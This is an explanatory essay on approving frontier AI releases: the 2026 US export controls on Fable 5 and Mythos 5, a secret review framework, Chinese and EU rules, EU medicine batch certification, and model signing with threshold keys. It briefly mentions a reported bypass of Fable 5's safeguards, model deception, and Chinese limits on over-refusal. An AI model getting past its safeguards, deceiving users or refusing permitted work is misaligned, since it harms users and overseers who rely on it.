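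The factual dispute was about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work.

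Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had said at launch that no developer could make safeguards perfect. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. This last argument is strong, since an approver has to compare a model with what is already available. But Anthropic was judging how serious a fault in its own product was three days after launch, when a developer has the most reason to find a fault minor. The government has not published the evidence that would let outsiders choose between the two accounts.

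Anthropic had limited means of appeal. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, filed the lawsuit.

### The terms of the models' return

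On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in talks and said that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach someone who should not have it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the clearance also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

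Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 returned with an additional filter that might also block harmless requests. The directive therefore produced a technical change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company and several large technology companies also began work on a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. Such a scale might have narrowed the June dispute, in which one side saw a weapon and the other saw a few minor flaws.

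The government also obtained promises about future models. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic's commitments in the 30 June letter were to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The company also offered to expand early access for government testers and supply technical staff to help them (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

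Anthropic made these commitments, which may well be sensible, while the department was keeping the company's best products off the market. No statute specified what the department could ask for in return. An approver with that much discretion can use its decision on one release to bargain over the next.

Lutnick then announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" was awkward because the administration's executive order had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

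### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and intended to launch the model openly. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, the company instead began with a limited preview at the government's request. The preview was for a small group of partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. Sam Altman wrote "Bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

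Nobody has identified a legal power behind this request. HSF Kramer reports that officials responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy took part in the discussions. The government issued no public order or public finding about the model, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it would have risked getting a letter like Anthropic's.

According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". It accepted the arrangement as the best route to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on what it called "a repeatable process for future model releases". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Outsiders know of no test that GPT-5.6 passed between those dates.

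The request had one advantage over the action against Anthropic. Officials made it before general release, so the government could not take away a model that customers had already built on.

### The rules nobody published

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the order's 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. An unnamed official acknowledged that the document was not classified, but told Axios this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

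Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the records, collects the press reports in its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently defines neither "closed" nor "advanced" clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access and restricts its own employees' use.

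If the reports are right, the restriction on employees is the most interesting part because it would cover internal deployment, which rules on public release usually don't. It would apply for only a month, though, and only after the company has finished building the model. An employee who had used the model to write code in May might have to stop in June and could start again in July.

The White House plan to vet AI models exempts those with openly published weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption after officials met leading technology companies on 4 August. The government would struggle to control copies that are already public, and the exemption makes sense if open models are much weaker than closed ones. If they are not, it is hard to defend on safety grounds, because an open release, unlike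 a closed one, cannot be reversed.

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In the latest public development, the White House's cyber office refused in November to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Going into December 2026, outsiders therefore cannot establish the criteria, participants or means of appeal in the US review process for frontier models.

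### Is this licensing?

The administration says the review is voluntary and balances American leadership in AI against cybersecurity. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". It argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the action against Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen if they refused. HSF Kramer similarly advises its business clients that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part.

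Both positions are partly right, and each step has to be judged separately. The June directive was a form of licensing. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence, and Anthropic did not have permission until the department granted one or reversed its decision. The directive applied to two named models that had already been released, and it lasted 18 days.

The government had no formal authority over the release of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI acted as though it needed approval and waited for it. The think tank writes that OpenAI certainly took note of how Anthropic was treated. That is an inference about motive, though a very natural one, since the request came two weeks after the directive.

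The August framework, as reported, is closest to a veto, because the model can be released if officials do nothing. A participating developer gives the government 30 days, and nothing in the press reports indicates that officials can extend that period or forbid the release when it ends. If they object, they can ask for a delay, and the Commerce Department can send another letter. The power to refuse therefore comes from export control law, not the framework, and the developer cannot know in advance what would lead officials to use it.

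Knowing the threshold for government review matters for safety as well as fairness, because a developer can test against it early in training and fix problems before the government sees the model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a reasonable compromise in which officials keep the tests secret but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

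### Who gets favoured

Secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the big companies read the rules in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers. Developers of open models may not need to follow the framework, but a small company building its first closed frontier model would, and it would have to guess at requirements that its largest competitors had discussed with the White House.

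A government can also show favour through its choice of trusted partners. Early access is valuable in itself, so a body that controls it can reward friends without blocking a release. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals, for example, can fix its software first. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart, but offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

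Anthropic's history with the administration makes the charge of political leverage more serious. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous killing. When the June directive came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

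This is good evidence of hostility, but weaker evidence that hostility caused the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if hostility were the motive, and the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making a polite request when they had given Anthropic 90 minutes. This was partly because GPT-5.6 was not yet on general release, so they had time to ask, but hostility may also explain some of the difference.

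The public record is not enough to establish Lutnick's motives, and that is a flaw in the arrangement whatever they were. If the FDA refuses a drug from a company the president dislikes, it can cite trial results, but the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic contained no findings.

An approver can also make political demands in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned of "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions", such as demands that a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The institute prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI, which has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. Voluntary testing removes the leverage, but also the power to stop a dangerous model. The institute's concern is an argument for limiting the grounds on which an approver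 may refuse and requiring the approver to state them.

### The need for some way to act

Anthropic did almost everything that supporters of voluntary evaluation could ask. It showed the model to two governments, hired outside testers and admitted that its safeguards were imperfect, but neither the governments nor the testers had the power to stop the launch. Officials later received a report of a weakness and, by their account, the company would not act on it. They could then either accept the company's judgement or use whatever existing law they could apply.

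*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the directive as a safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument". On this reading, officials worried about what anybody might do with the model, but they restricted only foreigners because export law gave them no power over anyone else. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from everyone else, so the partial ban became a complete one.

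Even the administration's critics mostly accept the need for government authority over releases. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. In its statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the testing to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity.

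Necessity justifies giving the government some power to act quickly. An emergency might explain 90 minutes' notice and a letter without findings, but not why the findings were still missing in July or why officials kept the August framework secret after having two months to write it. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes a statutory review agency to replace what it calls "blunt tools", and bills such as the FRONTIER Act would have Congress write the rules.

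### China registers services before they open

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots open to the public.

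The process is officially called filing, a softer term than licensing. A draft from April 2023 required the assessment before a company offered its service to the public. The final Article 17 omits the word "before", and the older algorithm rules it refers to allow a provider to file within ten working days of starting its service. The regulator has still treated filing as a condition of launch. Baidu had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group since March 2023, and opened it to everyone at the end of August as one of the first services to clear the process. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the regulator, which requires apps built on them to display the model's name and filing number.

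Providers can also read the pass marks. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, required providers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last limit is unusual, and it is sensible because it penalises providers for making their models too cautious to be useful.

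The first of the 31 risks in China's test is inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Most of the others also concern what a service tells its users, such as discriminatory or false statements, more than what a capable model could help somebody do. American critics fear that officials might one day demand political changes to a model in return for its release. China already requires this, and publishing the criteria makes the approver predictable but doesn't make the criteria good.

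Article 2 of the Chinese rules exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally, or offer it only abroad, without filing under these rules.

### The EU acts afterwards

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without requiring approval before release. Every developer must write technical documentation, give customers the information they need to use the model properly, and summarise its training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

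A developer that has done all this may release its model without waiting for approval. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, the developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report at about the time of release. The office can ask questions about the report, but the developer doesn't need a reply to release the model.

Elsewhere, the Act requires outside approval before sale for some of the systems it calls high-risk. The approval comes from notified bodies, which are testing and certification organisations, often private companies, designated by a national authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company selling a system that identifies people by their faces will need a notified body's certificate unless it has fully followed official technical standards. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices,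 goes through that process. For most other high-risk uses, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, the company checks its own compliance. A notified body may therefore have to approve a face recognition system built on a frontier model, even though nobody outside the model's developer approves the model itself.

The Commission does have a power that resembles the American directive. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the rules or poses a serious systemic risk. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer to fix the problem. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Had the Commission shared Lutnick's concern about Fable 5, it could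 have used a statute written for the purpose, though it would still have been acting after the model was in use.

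## How does a Qualified Person release a batch of medicine?

In the European Union, a drug company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a regulator has authorised the product and a Qualified Person (QP) has certified the batch, whereas a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without anyone else's permission. The QP is a named professional with a personal legal duty to ensure that each batch meets the rules. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC*, the EU's main law on medicines for people, a company cannot get a manufacturing licence unless it has the services of at least one QP. The system is relevant to AI because every release is certified by a named person who usually works for the company.

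### Approving a drug and certifying a batch

A regulator approves a medicine once. Its reviewers study the trials, weigh the benefits against the harms and, if they are satisfied, grant a marketing authorisation. The authorisation also specifies the ingredients, the manufacturing process, the factories and the tests that the finished product has to pass. The QP has the narrower job of checking whether the company made and tested each batch as the authorisation describes.

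A QP who compared a batch of thalidomide with its specification would have been right to certify it. The tablets that harmed so many children were properly made, but the drug itself was dangerous. Stopping it took a reviewer like Frances Kelsey, who was asking whether it should be sold at all.

When regulators approve a drug, they cannot know that a valve will stick or a supplier will send the wrong powder six years later. A good medicine can kill people if one batch is contaminated, and only someone who checks that batch can prevent those deaths.

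### From the factory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company presses paracetamol tablets at a plant in Ireland and puts them into blister packs at another in Spain. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, sets out what must happen before a pharmacy can receive them.

Each plant needs its own QP. The Irish QP signs a confirmation that the pressing followed good manufacturing practice and the written agreement between the plants. The Spanish QP, who certifies the finished batch, can rely on that confirmation or take responsibility for every stage. If they share responsibility, they need a formal document setting out each QP's duties, including who judges the effect of anything that went wrong.

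The Spanish QP then needs evidence on the 21 matters that the annex requires a QP to make sure of. Someone must have documented the whole supply chain, preferably as a diagram, and audited the factories that made the active ingredient. The batch records must be complete, and any investigation must have gone far enough to support certification. Open complaints and recalls also matter if they cast doubt on the batch.

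A Qualified Person (QP) may delegate all 21 checks to trained staff or outside firms. The QP must personally ensure only that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements and that the register records the certification. Delegation is realistic because nobody could inspect a supply chain afresh for every batch, but it means that a QP largely certifies that other people's checks took place. The European Commission accepts this, provided the QP has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

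The laboratory compares samples of the tablets with the limits in the authorisation. If the company had made the tablets in India, it would also have to test them inside the EU to identify what they contained and measure at least the active ingredients, unless the EU had a suitable agreement with India. The company could take the samples at the Indian factory, but it would then have to show that they represented the tablets that arrived, and occasionally test samples taken after arrival.

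Suppose a dryer in Ireland ran too hot for twenty minutes. The QP may still certify the batch if the tablets meet every registered specification and an investigation concludes that the effect on them was negligible. The company must also correct the cause. This exception gives the QP some discretion over how the batch was made, but the QP cannot use it if the tablets fail a registered specification, however harmless the failure looks.

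Once satisfied, the QP records the certification in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. The batch certificate lists the product, its strength, the batch number and the countries where the company will sell it. On the certificate, the QP also states that every manufacturing stage complied with good manufacturing practice and the authorisation, then adds their name, signature and the date.

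Until the QP certifies the batch, the tablets stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The company has to keep them apart from saleable stock, for example with separate storage and labels or with a computer system that blocks their release. The warehouse moves them into saleable stock only after a formal notice of certification. This is an approval requirement in the strict sense, because a batch stays unreleased until the QP acts on it.

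### Why the signature counts

A QP normally needs a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, followed by two years of practical experience. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, a longer degree can reduce the experience required to as little as six months, and the national regulator must register or approve the QP.

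The law places the duty on the Qualified Person (QP) "without prejudice to their relationship" with the manufacturer, so an employment contract does not reduce it. A country can suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

The manufacturer must also give the QP the resources and access that the job requires. If the QP works remotely, this includes equipment and support for certifying batches and completing the register electronically, as GMP Publishing's *EMA Q&A on Remote Batch Certification and QP Residency* explains. The manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its QP unexpectedly, which makes it harder to remove one who refuses to certify a batch.

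The EU's new medicines directive does not change this arrangement much. The EU published it on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The final compromise text, which the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, keeps the QP, the certification of each batch and the register. It adds subjects such as chemical engineering to the list of acceptable degrees. A suspension will cover all the manufacturing licences concerned, so a QP who serves several companies could not go on signing for the others. QPs will also have to audit and visit the satellite sites where some companies will do part of their manufacturing.

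Companies that struggle to recruit QPs had hoped for more. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, an industry news report, says that the qualification rules "do not bring a real relief".

Annex 16 also looks stable for now. *General Regulatory Update* (Neary, 2026), a presentation for the Irish medicines regulator, lists the manufacturing guidelines under revision, and Annex 16 is not among them.

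### The manufacturer pays

The QP is not very independent, because the manufacturer chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. A manufacturer who is an individual with the right qualifications may even act as their own QP, under both the old directive and the new text. EU lawmakers evidently cared more about having a competent person whom a regulator could hold to account than about having an outsider.

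The risk to a QP's own career partly makes up for their lack of independence, because a QP who signs falsely may never work as one again. Refusing to sign may lose the company a batch, which is easier to accept when it makes many. The launch of a frontier model can determine a developer's results for the year, so a signatory inside the company would be under far more pressure to approve it than a QP is to approve a doubtful batch.

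The United States does not require a QP. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also reviews the production records before a batch goes out and checks that any errors have been fully investigated. It can therefore stop a batch, as a QP can. But the company chooses the unit's members, and none of them has to register with the FDA as a licensed signatory.

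Such a unit can fail by helping to hide the bad batches it should reject, as happened at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey. The company recalled its entire product line in 2005, after investigators found that laboratory staff had changed failing test results to passing ones. Four former employees, including a vice president responsible for quality control, later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

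A QP who could lose their licence might have been less willing to join in. But a QP who received the same doctored results in good faith would probably have signed, because nearly all the evidence a QP sees comes from the company.

### When a state laboratory tests again

EU countries may require a company to send samples from each batch of certain vaccines and blood products to an Official Medicines Control Laboratory, which tests them before the batch goes on sale. This official batch release adds a government check to the QP's certification. It makes most sense for products like these because they come from living material and vary more than simple chemicals do. Many of the vaccines are also given to healthy infants, for whom a bad batch would be especially hard to justify.

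EUR-Lex's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2019), the consolidated text of the current law, gives the laboratory 60 days to test a batch. The compromise text from the Council of the EU shortens this to 30 days, which the laboratory can extend to 60 if necessary. Companies will also have to make reasonable efforts to send samples when they begin their own tests, so that both sets of tests can run at the same time. If one country's laboratory has already passed a batch, the others must accept the result.

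A second laboratory helps only if somebody acts on its findings. In April 1955, the US government licensed several companies to sell the new polio vaccine. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which killed ten people and paralysed well over a hundred. Officials had cleared batches mainly by reading the companies' own test records.

According to the physician Paul Offit's history of the disaster, a government scientist named Bernice Eddy had tested samples of Cutter's vaccine in 1954 and seen monkeys become paralysed. She told her superior, but the warning did not reach the committee that advised on licensing. Like the outside assessors now at OpenAI, Eddy could evaluate a product but could not block its release.

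### When the specification misses the danger

State laboratories and QPs both check a batch against an approved specification, so they can miss a hazard that the specification omits. In July 2018, European regulators began recalling versions of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because an active ingredient made by the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency linked the impurity to changes the company had made to its manufacturing process in 2012. Nobody had expected NDMA, so routine testing did not cover it. QPs had been certifying affected batches for years, though most of them had probably done their job properly.

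Regulators could at least add a limit for NDMA to the specification, because they knew enough about it to set one and chemists knew how to measure it. Companies could then test later batches for it.

There is no agreed specification of safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI model. Regulators can state how much paracetamol a tablet may contain and how to measure it, but nobody has agreed how often a model may deceive its user, in what circumstances, or how to test for it. OpenAI's partly unpublished "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra does not provide such a specification, and a model could meet China's published pass marks for chatbots and still be very good at breaking into computers.

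Sampling also works differently for AI models. A drug company tests some of its tablets because tablets vary, and it can learn a good deal about the rest from a fair sample. Copies of a model's weights are identical, which a computer can quickly confirm, but the same model's behavior varies across millions of different requests. No set of test questions reliably represents what users and attackers will ask next year.

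An update that changes the weights is therefore more like a new formula than a new batch. A drug company has to go back to the regulator to change a drug's formula, and the QP cannot approve the change. The FDA lets makers of medical AI get some changes approved in advance, but a medical device has a stated purpose to test it against.

Drug regulators are cautious about AI in medicine factories for similar reasons. Neary notes that in July 2025 EU regulators published a draft Annex 22 on using AI to make medicines. The draft would keep generative models, and models that continue learning while in use, out of critical tasks. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* suggests companies might be able to try AI-driven quality control release under the new law's "regulatory sandboxes", which allow experiments under close supervision. The AI would still be checking a medicine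 that has a specification.

### What an AI developer could copy

Some of the QP system would work without agreement on what safe behaviour is. A register would be the easiest part to copy. The developer would record each version it released, who approved it and when, and keep the entries for inspectors. If the developer also recorded refusals, which a QP's register need not include, outsiders with access could learn whether OpenAI's management or its Safety and Security Committee stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

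The requirement for a complete record would also work for AI models. The record would cover the training data and methods, the safeguards, and every safety test, including any the model failed before someone changed or reran it. The rule on deviations would be particularly useful. If a training run departed from the plan, nobody could sign until someone had investigated the cause and recorded the likely effect.

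A named signatory is easy to appoint, but giving that person a QP's standing is harder. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, two executives made the release decisions, and no regulator had checked their qualifications or could suspend them. No university course prepares anyone to certify a frontier model. A QP who clashes with one manufacturer can look for work at many others, but an AI signatory who refused a launch would have only a few frontier developers to turn to.

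The signature also needs legal backing. GMP Publishing's *EMA: Q&A on QP Certification Without Physical EU Import* reports that QPs have no formal role under EU law in certifying batches that companies make and sell outside the EU and never bring into it. The paperwork for those batches should not refer to EU legislation. If an AI company appointed its own "qualified person", with no licence at stake and no inspector entitled to read the register, that person's signature would similarly lack legal backing.

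With legal backing, an AI signatory could already usefully certify that customers are getting the model the company tested, with the safeguards it described to evaluators. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with an additional filter, for example, a signatory could have certified that the filter was running wherever Anthropic offered the model. An outside approver would first have to judge whether the filter's design was good enough, because the signatory needs an approved design to check the model against.

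## How can a release be made impossible without a second party's consent?

A medicine factory keeps each batch in quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies it, but a warehouse worker could still ship it without certification. Software can enforce a similar rule more strictly, because a computer can check for an approver's digital signature whenever it loads a program and stop if there isn't one. Phones and games consoles already do this, and an AI developer could set up its servers to load a model's weights only after an independent approver had signed them.

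A release is impossible without a second party's consent only if that party holds a key that the developer cannot use or replace, and someone other than the developer controls the machine that checks for approval. Cryptographers solved the problem of managing such keys long ago. Controlling the machine is harder, because a developer often runs its own models and always starts with a copy of the weights.

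### How a computer checks a signature

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a machine can check who approved it and whether it has changed since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work among three roles. A developer writes and tests the code, a signer controls the signing key, and a verifier, usually a program on the user's device, checks the signature.

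The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret, ideally inside a device built to protect it, and gives the public key to everyone who will need to check signatures.

1. The signer's computer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, the hash. A common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
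2. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The user's device hashes the file it has received and uses the public key to compare that hash with the signature.
4. If they match, the device runs the file. Otherwise it stops.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows why only the private key can produce a valid signature. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody altered the file so that its hash became 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real public keys replace 33 with a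 number hundreds of digits long.

The device also needs a genuine copy of the public key. Cooper and colleagues call the stored copy a trust anchor and note that it is trustworthy only if it is properly installed and protected. Anyone who can replace a device's trust anchor can make the device accept their own signatures.

The signer may belong to the developer's organisation or be an independent party. App stores use an independent signer. Apple reviews other companies' iPhone apps, and the phone will not normally run an app without a signature that traces back to Apple. This gives Apple release authority over those apps, which it can enforce because the check happens on a phone that the app's developer doesn't control. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers, however, controls the machines where such a check would happen.

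### Signing a model

A model consists mostly of files of numbers, and the same method works on them. It is arguably more useful for models than for ordinary programs, because nobody can find tampering by reading billions of weights, as a programmer might by reading code. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signing models at every stage from training to use.

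Google worked on a signing tool with the chip maker NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the tool, which lets a user sign or verify a model with one command. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) then set out a standard format for the signatures.

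The tool hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The signer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file, and swapping any of them makes the check fail. The signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would hash a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes, and several computers could share the work.

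Some developers have begun to sign their own models. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign each version of the models it distributes, and IBM has signed preview versions of its Granite models. OpenSSF explains that the team deploying a model is often not the team that trained it, so it needs a way to confirm that the files are genuine. IBM's signature shows a customer that a file came from IBM, but not that anyone outside IBM agreed to the release.

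An outside approver could sign the same manifest with its own key, and servers could require both signatures using existing cryptography. Someone would have to choose the manifest's contents carefully, because a model's behavior for customers depends on its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the server code, as well as its weights. If the approver signed only the weights, the developer could switch off a filter without invalidating the signature.

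Including the filters and instructions fixes this, but every small change to them then needs a new signature. The format also has an optional section for annotations, and Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and compliance information. An approver could use that section to limit its consent, for example to a preview for named customers. But a server would have to read and enforce the limit, because the signature would remain valid wherever someone copied the files.

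### A valid signature on harmful software

A signature establishes that whoever controlled a particular key signed particular bytes. Whether the software is safe depends on what the signer did before signing.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network in September 2019, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a summary by the US Congress's audit agency. The intruders first inserted harmless test code into Orion to see whether they could. In February 2020 they began inserting a hidden back door into a file that later went out in Orion's regular updates.

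*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how SolarWinds signed the file with its own legitimate certificate. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, because the update came from SolarWinds and nobody had altered it after signing. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received it. The intruders chose a smaller number of them to spy on, including US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye finally detected an intrusion in its own systems that November.

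The intruders changed the SolarWinds program while the company's computers were building it from source code. A second signer who only confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds would still have approved it. A signer who had built the program separately from the same source would have got a different file and could have asked why.

SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this check. Its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a build process that gives an identical result each time, runs in three separate environments and produces signed records of every step. Staff verify those records before release. An intruder would now have to compromise several systems at once. But SolarWinds still owns all of them, so they don't protect customers from a bad decision by the company.

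An AI approver could not easily repeat the developer's work, because it would have to train the model again at enormous cost, and large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. The approver can confirm that the files going to customers are the ones it tested, but it mostly has to rely on the developer's records for the history of those files.

Independent signers also make mistakes. Windows normally requires Microsoft's signature on new drivers, the programs that control hardware and have deep access to the system. In 2021 Microsoft found that it had signed a malicious driver called Netfilter, which its maker had submitted through the ordinary approval programme. Windows computers that accepted the driver because of its valid signature were working as intended, so reliable enforcement of a signer's decisions does not show how often the signer catches errors.

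### Requiring several keys

If one private key is enough to approve a release, anyone who steals it can approve one, and an approver who loses it cannot approve anything. Threshold signing avoids both problems by requiring a set number of separate key holders to take part in signing. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of the three holders can sign.

Designers can give each holder an ordinary key and have the system block a release until enough holders have signed it. They can also split one key into shares. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, showed how in 1979, using the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and the line is *y* = 5 + 2*x*. Three holders receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret at *x* = 0, but one holder alone has a single point, which is consistent with every possible secret.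 Real schemes use the same idea with arithmetic on remainders. Newer methods let the holders sign jointly without putting the key back together. For release decisions, counting separate signatures is usually better because anyone can see afterwards who approved, whereas a signature made from shares normally looks the same whoever took part.

Suppose each key has a 0.05 probability of being stolen, independently of the others. Under 2-of-3, a thief can forge an approval after stealing exactly two keys or all three:

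3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is under three quarters of one percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. A 2-of-2 scheme does even better, at 0.05², or 0.25 percent. But keys also have to be there when someone needs them. If each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, because of illness or a broken device, 2-of-2 blocks a release whenever either holder is missing:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

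A 2-of-3 scheme fails only if at least two holders are missing:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The spare key cuts the share of blocked releases from 19 percent to 2.8 percent. It also roughly triples the risk of forgery, but that risk is very low to begin with, so most organisations would accept the increase.

These probabilities depend heavily on the keys being compromised independently. Suppose all three holders keep their keys on the same model of device, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it exposes every key. The probability of forgery rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7 percent, and the shared flaw accounts for more than half of it. Using devices from different makers and keeping them in different buildings may therefore improve security more than adding a fourth key.

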